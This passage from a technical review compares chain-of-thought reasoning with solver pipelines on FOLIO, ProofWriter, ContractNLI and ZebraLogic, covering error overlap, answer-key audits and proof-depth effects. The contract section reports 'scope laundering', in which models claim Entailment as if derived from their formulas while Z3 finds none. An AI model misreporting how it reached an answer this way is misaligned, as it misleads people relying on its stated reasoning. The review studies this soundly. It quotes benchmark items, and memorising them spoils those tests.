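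Faulty problems may be concentrated among the shared misses, because two methods that both reason correctly will both disagree with a wrong label. *ASTRA* (2026) found this pattern in a different task, answering questions about tables, where one method reads the table as text and the other writes code. Its error analysis also covered questions that only one method missed, and the annotation errors were heavily concentrated among those that both missed. This makes an extreme case like the one above less likely for FOLIO, but only a check of all 182 problems could settle it. The next section describes a later audit of FOLIO that is relevant to this question.

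Which problems count as faulty is also open to some argument. The researchers attributed the error to the benchmark when the reader must guess that a name belongs to an animal, but to LINC in the similar problem where the reader must assume that Harry is a person. Three of the four animal problems also contain a premise that looks misworded, which strengthens the case for calling those three faulty. Restoring all four to the count makes the overlap 9, compared with about 7 expected by chance, which hardly changes the result.

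FOLIO attaches several conclusions to each set of premises, so one bad premise can make several problems faulty. For example, three of the 16 faulty problems are about the same character, Rock. The calculation that gave "once in a thousand" treats the problems as independent, so it overstates how surprising the overlap of 21 is.

On the five shared misses that survived the check, the two methods failed for different reasons. Chain of thought did not find the proof in any of them, since all five need a long or tangled one. LINC failed in four ways:

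- In one problem, GPT-4 wrote both NotLiveAtHome and ¬LiveAtHome, which Prover9 treats as unrelated.
- In one, it left out background knowledge about two people, Rose and Jerry.
- In two, none of the ten translations ran, because of predicates used with different numbers of arguments.
- In one, it translated an "if … then" in the conclusion as an "and".

The problem about Rose and Jerry shows how this can happen. Its premises include these:

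1. All students are humans.
2. If someone studies, they are a student.
3. A person either studies or teaches.
4. No young person teaches.
5. Rose is young or a student.

The conclusion that Rose is a human or Jerry is a manager is True, because Rose is human whether she is a student or young. If Rose is a student, she is human by premise 1. If Rose is young, she does not teach, so she studies, is a student and is human. GPT-4's chains of thought handled the first case but stopped at the second, with the claim that nothing follows about a young Rose. One chain then added a second error by treating "uncertain or false" as false. Prover9 can easily prove the conclusion, but only if the formulas state that Rose is a person, since premises 3 and 4 apply to persons. GPT-4 had left that out of its formulas.

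### How similar are the wrong answers?

The joint table counts a shared miss even if the two methods gave different wrong labels. For a stricter comparison, Olausson and colleagues defined a similarity score for any two methods A and B:

sim(A, B) = (problems where A and B give the same wrong label) / (problems where at least one of them is wrong)

A score of 1 means the two methods make exactly the same mistakes, and 0 means they have no mistakes in common. The researchers computed this score for LINC and three ways of prompting GPT-4 without a solver. These were chain of thought; "naive" prompting, which asks for the label alone; and "scratchpad" prompting, in which GPT-4 writes formulas as in LINC but then chooses the label itself.

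The three prompting methods had pairwise scores of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, while LINC's scores with them were 0.14, 0.21 and 0.22. GPT-4 also writes formulas in the scratchpad method, yet its mistakes there resemble those from the other prompts much more than they resemble LINC's. This suggests that handing the deduction to a solver changed the pattern of errors, rather than writing formulas. However, GPT-4 may have made little use of its own formulas when it chose the label.

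If two methods made 45 and 50 unrelated errors, they would share about 12 misses out of the 83 problems that at least one got wrong, for a score of at most 0.15. LINC's scores are close to this baseline. The scores among the three prompting methods are far above it, because all three rely on the same model to do the reasoning. Another prompt of the same sort is therefore a poor second opinion when one of these methods fails, and a solver's answer is much more independent.

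Some of the 53 problems in the joint table that only one method missed must reflect random variation in GPT-4's outputs, since even one run of chain of thought would miss a few problems that another run got right. But the prompting methods were subject to the same variation and still made largely the same mistakes, which suggests that it doesn't account for all 53.

The analysis has other limits. The researchers classified the errors by reading the outputs, and a chain that both misses a proof and takes an invalid step could reasonably be classified as either type. A paired table also cannot show what makes a problem hard for one method, because FOLIO's problems differ in length, wording and logical form. The appendix repeats the comparison with StarCoder+, and the two methods' errors overlap even less. But with chain of thought, StarCoder+ mostly answered True whatever the problem was, so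 the low overlap is weak evidence about reasoning.

### Newer models

There appears to be no published table cross-tabulating chain-of-thought and solver results on the same problems for any model from 2025 or 2026, though several later studies report related figures.

Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, ran LINC and chain of thought on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On the full FOLIO validation set of 204 problems, chain of thought beat LINC by 3 to 20 points with every model. They also compared the labels for Qwen2.5 7B. As with GPT-4, chain of thought gave too few Uncertain answers and LINC gave too many. LINC's excess was often due to the model writing overlapping predicates such as Dog and CuteDog.

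Models also claim too much outside FOLIO. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tests inference from legal texts, models that answered directly often said a statement followed from the text when the text neither implied nor contradicted it.

*Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a paired comparison. Qwen2.5 7B attempted the same problems in ordinary language, in computer code and with truth tables. Exactly one of the three formats succeeded on 16.7% of the FOLIO problems and 35.8% of the ProofWriter problems. The model did all the reasoning itself in every format, without running the code or calling a solver, so these figures are evidence only that changing the format changes which problems a model solves. Nearly two thirds of the failures in ordinary language involved either the fallacy of the converse or a case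 the model missed, as GPT-4 did with the young Rose.

The best recent evidence comes from *Prove What You Can*, which tested five models on the same 182 FOLIO problems. The models are mostly small and cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rather than the strongest of 2026. On average, chain of thought scored 80.9% and LINC 78.0%. This 2.9-point gap is almost the same as for GPT-4. LINC still leads on ProofWriter, but its lead has narrowed from 26 points to about 9.

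The study's percentages can also be used to calculate a joint table for two slightly different methods. The first replaces ordinary chain of thought with a structured proof, after which the model gives its own verdict. The second replaces LINC with a single translation of the whole problem for Prover9, without a vote. Across all five models, there are 910 pairs of answers. Both methods were right in 641 pairs, only the model's own verdict was right in 108, only the solver was right in 64, and neither was right in 97.

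| | GPT-4 (2023) | Five models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on definite answers, model's own reasoning | 81% | 91% |
| Precision on definite answers, solver | 93% | 94% |
| Recall on definite answers, model's own reasoning | 75% | 77% |
| Recall on definite answers, solver | 60% | 67% |
| Definite answers where the key is Uncertain, model's own reasoning | 25% | 8% |
| Shared misses, actual | 21 of 182 | 97 of 910 |
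| Shared misses, if errors were unrelated | 12 | 36 |

The largest change is in the model's own reasoning. The newer models claim nonexistent proofs far less often, so the solver has lost most of its advantage in precision. They still miss proofs about as often as GPT-4 did, so their remaining errors look more like a solver's, with too many Uncertain answers. The prompt may explain part of the change, since it makes the model set out what it would have to show for True and for False before answering.

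The overlap also seems to have grown. When the model's own answer was wrong, the solver was right in 40% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4. But the 182 problems still include the 16 that Olausson and colleagues judged ambiguous or faulty, and each now counts five times, once per model. If both methods missed all 16 with every model, those problems would account for 80 of the 97 shared misses, leaving 17, only slightly more than the 12 expected by chance.

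## Errors in the answer keys, and what counts as following

The 16 flawed problems among the shared misses were found only because both methods got them wrong. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked a whole split of FOLIO, regardless of how models had answered. They found wrong labels on about one in twelve conclusions, and far more errors in the benchmark's formulas. Correcting these errors still leaves a disagreement about what "follows" means, because people, unlike solvers, use knowledge that the premises don't state.

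### The audit of FOLIO and MALLS

The audit mainly covered reference formulas, a benchmark's own translations of its sentences. A PhD student and a research fellow, both trained in logic, each checked half of the items and then reviewed the other's half. They disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, and settled these cases by discussion.

MALLS is a collection of about 28,000 sentences paired with formulas, all written by GPT-4. Its creators describe 1,000 of the pairs as checked by humans, and the reviewers took the first 100 of those.

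| | FOLIO validation split | MALLS sample |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong reference formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| of which syntax errors | 29 | 3 |
| of which meaning errors | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |

One MALLS sentence is that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its reference formula means the reverse, that every relaxing vacation has both. As a control, the reviewers checked 213 formulas from a collection of logic exercises that an automatic grader had already verified. They found no errors, so they were probably not just unusually strict.

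The 42.5% figure is the share of items that are wrong, not the share of sentences. The 275 FOLIO items consist of 202 single conclusions and 73 sets of premises, with about six sentences per set, and a whole set counts as wrong if any of its formulas is wrong. If every faulty item had exactly one wrong sentence, the rate per sentence would be 117 out of roughly 640, or 18%. The true rate is higher if some sets contain several errors. At least 44 of the 117 faulty items must be conclusions, because there are only 73 sets of premises.

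FOLIO's training data has errors too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that one training problem has a wrong premise formula, which may have caused a wrong label, and that six others have similar issues.

### Wrong formulas and wrong labels

Only the 202 conclusions have labels, and the reviewers corrected 17 of these labels (8.4%). They also ran the solver Z3 on FOLIO's original formulas, and its label differed from the published one for about 36 conclusions (18%). Since only 17 published labels were wrong, the published label must have been right in more than half of these mismatches, and the formulas wrong. Brunello and colleagues attribute 2% to background knowledge that the text leaves out.

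A wrong formula can also leave the label unchanged. One FOLIO conclusion is that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows. Its reference formula uses the predicate Perform, while the premises use PerformOftenIn, so no solver could prove the conclusion from them. The correct label happens to be Uncertain, so checking the label against the formulas would not reveal the mistake.

Comparisons of chain of thought with a solver are scored on labels, so the relevant figure is 8.4% rather than 42.5%. That is still large compared with the gap in the LINC experiments, where chain of thought got 137 problems right and LINC got 132. Correcting a label changes both scores equally if the two methods gave the same answer, but it can take a point from one and give it to the other if their answers differed. Three such corrections in LINC's favour would have put it ahead by 135 to 134.

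Nobody appears to have checked whether this happened. The audit re-scored translations but not answers. It also used a different release of FOLIO from the LINC experiments, with some premises reworded. Olausson and colleagues had already removed 22 problems from theirs, so the 17 wrong labels can't simply be carried over to the 182 problems.

### One reference formula for several readings

The audit greatly changed measured translation accuracy. The researchers gave each FOLIO item, with a list of predicates, to three models and counted a translation as correct only if Z3 could prove it logically equivalent to the reference.

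| Model | Original references | Corrected references | Corrected, unambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 65.0% |

With the original references, the three models look almost equally good. Even a perfect translator could have matched at most 57.5% of those references, because the rest were wrong, and this limit hid most of Gemma's lead. Besides correcting the references, the reviewers cleaned up the predicate lists, which may have made the task easier and contributed to the gain.

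On MALLS, Gemma matched 66% of the original references although only 58% of them were correct, so it must have reproduced some of the errors. The original predicate lists may have led Gemma to make these errors, or it may tend to make some of the same errors as GPT-4.

Some sentences remain ambiguous even after the errors are corrected. The reviewers called a sentence ambiguous if it had several defensible translations that were not logically equivalent, even with the predicates fixed. "Some pets" may mean at least one pet or at least two. "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not rule out a pet that is both. A benchmark with one reference formula per sentence counts only one reading as correct.

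A model cannot reliably guess whether a reference formula in FOLIO treats "either … or" as exclusive. Schoelkopf and colleagues set the rule that it is always exclusive, but Olausson and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the formulas. The formula for "A man is either kind or evil" is exclusive, while the one for an animal that is "either a rabbit or a squirrel" is not. A model that always follows the rule will fail on the second sentence.

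Scoring labels is more lenient than scoring formulas when a sentence is ambiguous, because the choice of reading affects the label only if the proof depends on it. It is also a weaker test of translation, since wrong formulas can still lead to the right label, as Brunello and colleagues point out in their survey of the field.

The corrected references also contain judgement calls. The reviewers disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous on 10.2% of the FOLIO items, then adopted one convention for each type of ambiguity, such as reading "either … or" as exclusive. Other reviewers could defend different conventions, which would produce somewhat different counts.

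Auditing a benchmark is slow, but a model can speed it up. In a simulation, a reviewer who never makes mistakes had to check 76% of FOLIO's items in random order before 90% of the formulas were correct. When Gemma first judged and corrected the formulas, and the reviewer started with those it had marked as uncertain or wrong, checking 20% of the items was enough. However, errors that Gemma misses end up at the back of the queue, where a reviewer with limited time may never reach them.

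### One problem, two correct answers

FOLIO's policy on background knowledge is to write it down. Schoelkopf and colleagues added commonsense facts as extra premises where a proof needed them, for example that location is transitive. They did not do this everywhere. One of LINC's errors was on a problem with these premises, slightly reworded:

1. Jane does not like any animal that barks.
2. All dogs are animals that bark.
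3. Jane likes any animal that jumps.
4. Any animal with legs jumps.
5. Any terricolous (ground-living) animal has legs.
6. If KiKi does not jump and has no legs, then it is terricolous or has legs.

The conclusion is that KiKi neither barks nor is a dog. FOLIO's label is True, and LINC answered Uncertain.

Most readers will assume that KiKi is an animal. Suppose it neither jumps nor has legs. Then it is terricolous or has legs (premise 6), and in either case it has legs (premise 5), which contradicts the supposition. So KiKi jumps or has legs, and in either case it jumps (premise 4). Jane therefore likes it, which means it does not bark and so is not a dog. The label True is correct.

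But none of the premises establishes that KiKi is an animal. KiKi could be a toy robot that has legs and barks. All six premises would hold, because the first five are only about animals and the sixth applies only if KiKi has no legs. The conclusion would be false for this robot but true for a silent one, so the correct answer based on the premises as written is Uncertain.

The strict reader can still prove that KiKi is not a dog, which is half of the conclusion. If KiKi were a dog, premise 2 would make it an animal that barks, but the argument above would then show that it does not bark, which is a contradiction. Only the claim about barking needs the unstated fact.

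LINC's answer was right by the strict standard, but its translation was faulty by either standard. In the formulas Olausson and colleagues print, GPT-4 used the predicate NotLike for premise 1 and Like for premise 3, so Prover9 could not have proved the conclusion even with Animal(KiKi) added. The example of Harry and "Walden" is similar, because GPT-4 also left out the stated fact that "Walden" is a book.

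When an error seems to come from missing background knowledge, one can test this by adding the disputed fact to the formulas and running the solver again. If the label now matches the key, the disagreement was only about what counts as following from the premises. Otherwise, the translation also contains an ordinary error.

### Which errors depend on the standard

The same question arises for chain of thought. By FOLIO's key, GPT-4 was wrong to answer False to "Platypuses are reptiles", but that answer is right if readers may use the fact that no mammal is a reptile. The key lets readers assume that Harry is a person but not that mammals aren't reptiles. One could defend this by saying that anyone who uses the name Harry takes for granted that he is a person, whereas the fact about mammals is zoology, which a test of deduction should exclude. But by FOLIO's own policy, the premises should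 have included the fact that Harry is a person.

| Case | Answer given | Strict standard | Background knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KiKi is not said to be an animal | Solver: Uncertain | Right label, faulty formulas | Error |
| Harry is not said to be a person | Solver: Uncertain | Right label, faulty formulas | Error |
| A "German politician" is German | Solver: Uncertain | Error | Error |
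| Platypuses are reptiles | Chain of thought: False | Error | Right label, faulty reasoning |
| Mike has an F1 visa | Chain of thought: True | Error | Error |

GPT-4's reasoning in the platypus case is faulty under both standards, because the model inferred False from a lack of evidence rather than from any fact about mammals. Syntax errors and using two names for the same concept are also faults under both standards.

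The third row assumes that even a strict reader may use the meanings of words, since otherwise almost nothing would follow from ordinary text. But the line between the meaning of a word and knowledge of the world isn't always clear. For example, Olausson and colleagues say GPT-4 made a translation error by not recording that Barutin Cove is a cove. A strict reader might object that the name doesn't prove this, since a village could also be called Barutin Cove.

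Schoelkopf and colleagues attribute about 5% of GPT-4's wrong answers on FOLIO to shortcuts based on common sense. Such shortcuts are errors only because FOLIO tests deduction from the premises.

### Contracts under the strict standard

The choice of standard matters more for real documents. *Know Your Limits* uses ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each problem asks whether a statement follows from a contract passage (Entailment), conflicts with it (Contradiction) or does neither (Neutral). These labels correspond to True, False and Uncertain.

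The original labels reflect how people would interpret the contract. The researchers relabeled a subset of the problems strictly, and 109 labels changed. Of these, 71 went from Entailment to Neutral and 18 from Contradiction to Neutral. The paper gives the subset's size as 400, but its label totals add up to 500, so between 18% and 22% of the subset's labels became Neutral. The corresponding figure from the FOLIO audit is only 2%, although that excludes any background knowledge already built into FOLIO's formulas.

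In one problem, the passage says the recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The statement to judge is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The strict label is Neutral, because the passage does not say that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

Five models then attempted the problems in several ways. In the first, the model chose a label directly without being asked for a worked argument, so this method does not test chain of thought as such. In the second, the model translated the text into formulas and judged what followed from them itself. In the third, Z3 did the deduction. The last two columns show the share of all problems where a method answered Entailment but the strict label was Neutral.

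| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, model judges formulas | Accuracy, solver | Unsupported Entailment, direct | Unsupported Entailment, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
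| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

With every model, direct answers claimed an unsupported entailment far more often than the solver did. The solver more often made the opposite error, answering Neutral when the label was Entailment. It did this on 5% to 27% of all problems, compared with 1% to 10% for direct answers. The LINC experiments showed the same pattern. The prompt for direct answers was the annotators' guideline, which says to rely only on the text and not to assume common business practices. The models still claimed unsupported entailments, so stating the standard in the prompt is not enough to make them follow it.

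The researchers conclude that models reach higher accuracy than the solver by relying on unstated assumptions. This is hard to accept as a full explanation under the strict labels, because a model that assumes its way from Neutral to Entailment is marked wrong. An unstated assumption can help only where the formulas leave out something the text says. The explanation would be much more plausible under the original labels, where Entailment was the correct answer to the 71 relabelled problems and the solver's Neutral would have been an error.

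Part of the solver's deficit comes from programs that never ran properly. These made up between 6% and 29% of the solver programs from four of the models, and the researchers counted them as errors. Among the programs that did run, the solver was right about 64% of the time for GPT-OSS and 59% for Llama, almost the same as when these models judged the formulas themselves. For DeepSeek and Qwen, a gap remains. All of Claude's programs eventually ran, but its solver accuracy of 74.5% is hard to interpret because it implies errors on 25.5% of the problems, while the breakdown of those errors adds up to only 12%.

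The better evidence for unstated assumptions comes from comparing a model's verdict on its formulas with what Z3 derives from the same formulas. In some cases the model reported Entailment or Contradiction as if it had followed the formal steps, while Z3 returned Neutral. The researchers call this "scope laundering". Its frequency ranged from 15.3% with GPT-OSS to 52.5% with Qwen. Excluding invalid programs lowers Qwen's figure to 28.6%.

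Unstated assumptions also affected the solver. The translation prompt instructed the models to write out assumptions from the legal context, and some added permissions and obligations that the contract did not contain.

### The case for each standard

The argument for allowing background knowledge is that people always leave things out. Olausson and colleagues cite the philosophers Paul Grice and Robert Stalnaker on "common ground", the information that speakers omit because they expect listeners to supply it. A reader who refuses to assume that Harry is a person has arguably misunderstood the text. It is also unrealistic to write down every fact that a complex problem might need, so *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) has a language model supply the missing facts to the solver.

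The argument against allowing unstated assumptions is that people don't agree on where to stop. One party to a contract may dispute in court an assumption that seems obvious to the other. Even the two annotators of the contract problems, who had a written guideline, agreed on only 81% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were about Entailment and Neutral.

One response is to model the disagreement. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) proposes counting a conclusion as true if more people would judge it true than false. A language model generates many plausible sets of beliefs, and a solver works out what follows from each. This suits everyday questions, but majority agreement does not prove a conclusion. For contracts, *Know Your Limits* suggests a different procedure, in which the solver finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn Neutral into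 a definite answer, and a lawyer decides whether to accept them.

### Fixing the standard in advance

Neither standard is correct for every purpose, so an evaluator has to choose one before looking at the answers. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to blame an ambiguous problem when a favoured method fails, but count the other method's failure as an error. The evaluator should state whether readers may use the meanings of words, obvious assumptions about what a name refers to (Harry is a person) and general facts about the world (no mammal is a reptile). The same rule should apply to every problem, including those that both methods got right.

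The simplest way to make the two standards agree is to add the missing facts to the premises. In the older release of FOLIO, the rules about talent shows applied to people in general, and no premise stated that Bonnie was a person. In the release that the audit used, the rules apply to "people in this club", and one of the premises is that Bonnie is in the club.

Adding premises makes the text less natural, so an evaluator may prefer to keep background knowledge separate. The corrected FOLIO data does this by storing the missing formula with each conclusion that needs it. Each such problem can then have two labels, one with the extra formula and one without, and chain-of-thought prompting and the solver can both be scored against each label. If the solver trails only on the labels that use the extra formula, the evaluator should check its formulas for missing facts. If it also trails on the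 other labels, missing background knowledge cannot fully explain the gap.

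## Experiments that change one feature of the problem

FOLIO's problems differ from one another in many ways, whereas a controlled experiment changes one feature of a problem and keeps the rest the same. If accuracy then falls, the change caused it. Researchers have varied proof length, irrelevant text and whether the premises contradict common knowledge. They have also compared puzzles that need a lot of search with questions that need little.

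Experiments that change one feature of a problem cannot show how often that feature occurs in the problems people want to solve, so they do not predict which method will score higher overall. Some features are also hard to change alone. For example, a longer proof needs more premises, which also makes the text longer.

### Benchmarks with no gap left

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compares the two methods without any of the usual additions, such as retries or voting. The model wrote either one chain of thought or one translation, which the solver ran once. If the solver rejected the translation, the system picked an answer at random.

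They first ran four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5) on three standard benchmarks. The third, LogicalDeduction, consists of puzzles about the order of a few objects, such as ranking cars from oldest to newest.

| Benchmark | Problems | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, proofs of up to five steps | 600 | 96.4–98.6% | 98.6–98.7% |
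| PrOntoQA, five steps | 500 | 100% | 100% |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | 99.7–100% | 98.7–99.7% |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, the methods differ by less than one point for every model. In 2023, GPT-4 scored about 26 points higher on ProofWriter with LINC than with chain of thought. The gap has shrunk mainly because chain of thought has improved. LINC used voting and this pipeline did not, but that explains little of the change, because the solver still gets nearly everything right without voting.

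The few errors left on ProofWriter may have little to do with the models. With the solver, each of the four models missed about eight of the 600 problems. They are unlikely to have made the same number of translation mistakes by chance, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the program that converts their formulas for Prolog. Wrong labels cannot be the main cause, since GPT-5 missed only about three problems when its chain-of-thought prompt included worked examples.

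Smaller models still show large gaps between the two methods, but not always in the same direction. Qwen3-32B did better with the solver than with chain of thought on all three benchmarks, by 2 to 10 points. GPT-5 nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter with chain of thought and only 45.0% with the solver. Guessing would score about 33%, so the solver result suggests that most of the model's translations never ran.

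### Longer proofs

To find a difference between the methods, Wang and colleagues generated problems with much longer proofs. Their program starts from a conclusion and builds a proof backwards, while a prover checks that the conclusion follows. A language model then turns the formulas into English. The problems span five levels of difficulty, with 300 at each level, from proofs of one or two steps to proofs of 14 to 17 steps.

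One of the longest problems has 24 statements about a baker called Mason, and the conclusion to judge is that he does not make unfrosted cakes. Mason does not run a popular shop, so he has not gained a reputation, so he does not create authentic desserts. He would create them if he both made unfrosted cakes and used quality ingredients, so the conclusion follows if he uses quality ingredients. Proving this takes most of the steps, because the text says only that he uses quality ingredients or prepares simple cakes. GPT-5 got this problem wrong and returned no reasoning.

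Wang and colleagues do not say which model produced their main results on these problems. It was probably GPT-5, since they analyse GPT-5's wrong chains of thought at the same five levels. They count 15 and 34 errors at the two easiest levels, close to the 14 and 30 implied by the main results. The small difference could come from a separate run.

| Steps | All problems: chain of thought | All problems: solver | True or False: chain of thought | True or False: solver | Uncertain: chain of thought | Uncertain: solver |
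|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67% | 75% | 97% | 99% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51% | 63% | 96% | 98% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36% | 57% | 94% | 98% |

The methods are nearly equal up to five steps, which matches the results on the standard benchmarks. Beyond five steps, the gap grows to 14 points, far more than chance would produce with 300 problems.

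Nearly all of the decline is on problems whose correct answer is True or False. At 14 to 17 steps, chain of thought was right on 43% of the True problems, 29% of the False ones and 94% of the Uncertain ones. The solver pipeline was right on 58%, 56% and 98%, respectively. Chain of thought therefore rarely answered True or False when neither could be proved. It was wrong on only 7 of 119 Uncertain problems, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 gave a definite answer on a quarter of the Uncertain problems in FOLIO.

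Wang and colleagues do not report which wrong labels the methods gave. Most of the missed proofs probably ended in the answer Uncertain, rather than in a mix-up of True and False, because a model that often guessed between True and False would also do so on many Uncertain problems. If so, both methods err towards caution. The prompt's instructions to use only explicit premises and not to treat similar concepts as identical may have encouraged this.

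The 94% is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model can correctly answer Uncertain without searching properly. GPT-5.5 often seems to have done this in the Prolog tests by Al-Negheimish and colleagues.

### Why the solver pipeline declines too

The pipeline scored more than 22 points lower on the longest proofs than on the shortest, although in theory proof length should matter little to a solver. The deduction probably stayed reliable, but a longer proof depends on more premises, and a faulty formula for any one of them is enough to break it.

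Syntax errors cannot explain much of the loss. When a translation is rejected, the system guesses among three labels and is wrong two times in three. At 14 to 17 steps, it missed only 2 of the 119 Uncertain problems, which implies that only about 3% of translations failed to run, if rejections were equally common for all three labels. Most of the missed proofs must therefore come from formulas that ran but did not preserve the problem's meaning. Wang and colleagues mention that the model did not reuse predicates consistently and applied rules to the wrong arguments.

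The pipeline's results on True and False problems are close to what a constant 96% chance of translating each step correctly would produce. If the number of steps is taken as the middle of each range, that rate gives 94%, 85%, 74%, 63% and 53%, compared with the actual 94%, 85%, 75%, 63% and 57%. The same calculation for chain of thought gives a reliability of about 95% per step in short proofs and just under 94% in the longest. Such small differences per step have little effect over two steps but compound over fifteen.

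### How far to trust the depth results

Wang and colleagues regard the solver's advantage on these problems as an upper bound. They generated the problems from formulas, so every sentence has a formula that fits it well, and the sentences are simple. FOLIO's sentences are harder to translate, and the solver has no such advantage there.

Another choice probably helped chain of thought. To remove badly worded problems, the researchers had a language model answer each problem from the English text and discarded those where its answer differed from the solver's. This also removes well-worded problems that are too hard for that model to answer from the text, so an unfiltered set might show a larger gap.

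The number of steps is also hard to define for an Uncertain problem, which has no proof to measure. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) defines depth using a procedure that applies all the rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats. The depth of a provable statement is the round in which it appears, and the depth of an unprovable one is the round in which nothing new can be added. The researchers also balanced the two kinds of problem by depth, because a model could otherwise learn that deep problems tend to have a particular answer. In the data from Wang and colleagues, between 35% and 44% of the problems at each level are Uncertain, so depth gives little information about the label.

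Problems with longer proofs also contain more text. Wang and colleagues pooled all 4,500 of their generated problems, including versions with distracting sentences, and sorted them by the number of rules, facts and negations.

| Fifth of the problems with | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest rules | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Most rules | 65.1% | 75.7% |
| Fewest facts | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Most facts | 68.7% | 78.1% |
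| Fewest negations | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Most negations | 78.9% | 86.3% |

This comparison is not a controlled experiment, because problems with many rules also tend to have long proofs. The table therefore cannot show whether the number of rules or the length of the proof causes the errors. Negations seem to matter less than either, at least for the solver.

The effect of one feature can also depend on another. *PrologMCP* (2026) compared models that answer directly, models trained to reason at length, and models that pass the deduction to Prolog. When GPT-4.1 answered directly, its accuracy fell with depth on problems without negation but rose with depth on problems with negation. Averaging over both kinds of problem would hide these trends. All the systems produced more text as proofs got deeper, but output grew much faster for the reasoning model o4-mini than for the Prolog pipeline.

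Newer models still have trouble with long proofs. On Al-Negheimish and colleagues' benchmark of 2,400 Prolog programs, reasoning models from 2026 did worse as the proofs grew longer, up to 22 steps, even though each proof is a simple chain.

### Search and implicit meaning

Deduction can be hard because the proof is long, or because there are many possible steps and most lead nowhere, even if each step is easy. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on problems that require a lot of search and on problems that require little search but a good understanding of ordinary language.

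For search, they used ZebraLogic's 1,000 grid puzzles. In one small puzzle, slightly reworded here, Arnold, Eric and Peter live in three houses in a row. Each has a different hair colour (brown, blonde or black) and a different favourite lunch.

1. The person with brown hair is in neither the first house nor the second.
2. Eric is the pizza lover.
3. The pizza lover is not in the third house.
4. Peter lives somewhere to the left of the person with blonde hair.
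5. Arnold eats spaghetti.

The brown-haired person must be in house 3, and Eric must be in house 1 or 2. A constraint solver can try putting Eric in house 1. Peter cannot be in the last house because someone lives to his right, so he would be in house 2. The blonde person would then have to be in house 3, but the person there has brown hair. The solver then backtracks, which means it undoes the choice that led to the contradiction. It tries Eric in house 2 and finds that Peter is in house 1 and Arnold in house 3.

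GPT-4o reached the same point in its chain of thought, then picked one of two possibilities without testing it, stating that Eric must be in house 1 and Peter in house 2. He and Wang report that the model generally used direct deduction rather than trial and error. A model can backtrack in a chain of thought, but it has to keep track of which statements depend on the guess and discard all of them if the guess fails.

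Larger puzzles have far more possible arrangements. A puzzle with three houses and three features has 216, and one with four of each has 331,776. Between these sizes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 12.5% with chain of thought, but only from 87.5% to 75% when it wrote constraints for a Python library. Puzzles with six houses and six features have about 10¹⁷ arrangements. Chain of thought solved none of them, and the Python method solved 12.5%. The Python method may have declined partly because every extra clue is another chance to write a wrong constraint. GPT-4o's Prolog programs failed on the largest puzzles because they ran out of memory.

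He and Wang tested language understanding with 300 questions from EntailmentBank and got the opposite result. For each question, the model gets a list of science facts and has to combine some of them to answer it.

| GPT-4o | ZebraLogic | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 28.2% | 81.8% |
| Prolog, no worked example | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Prolog, one worked example | 58.8% | not tested |
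| Python constraints, no worked example | 38.1% | not tested |
| Python constraints, one worked example | 71.7% | not tested |

One EntailmentBank question asks which measurement is best expressed in light-years. The facts provided include that light-years are used for measuring distance and that stars are light-years apart. In its chain of thought, GPT-4o combined these facts and answered "the distance between stars". In its Prolog program, it turned each fact into a separate predicate, and nothing connected the predicate for stars being light-years apart with the one for measuring distance. It then added its own rule for what is best expressed in light-years, which only "distance moved" and "distance travelled" satisfy.

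None of the question's facts defines "best expressed," so no answer follows from them by the strict standard of the previous section. EntailmentBank therefore rewards unstated assumptions of a kind that a solver cannot make, and the 54-point gap is weak evidence about deduction from complete premises.

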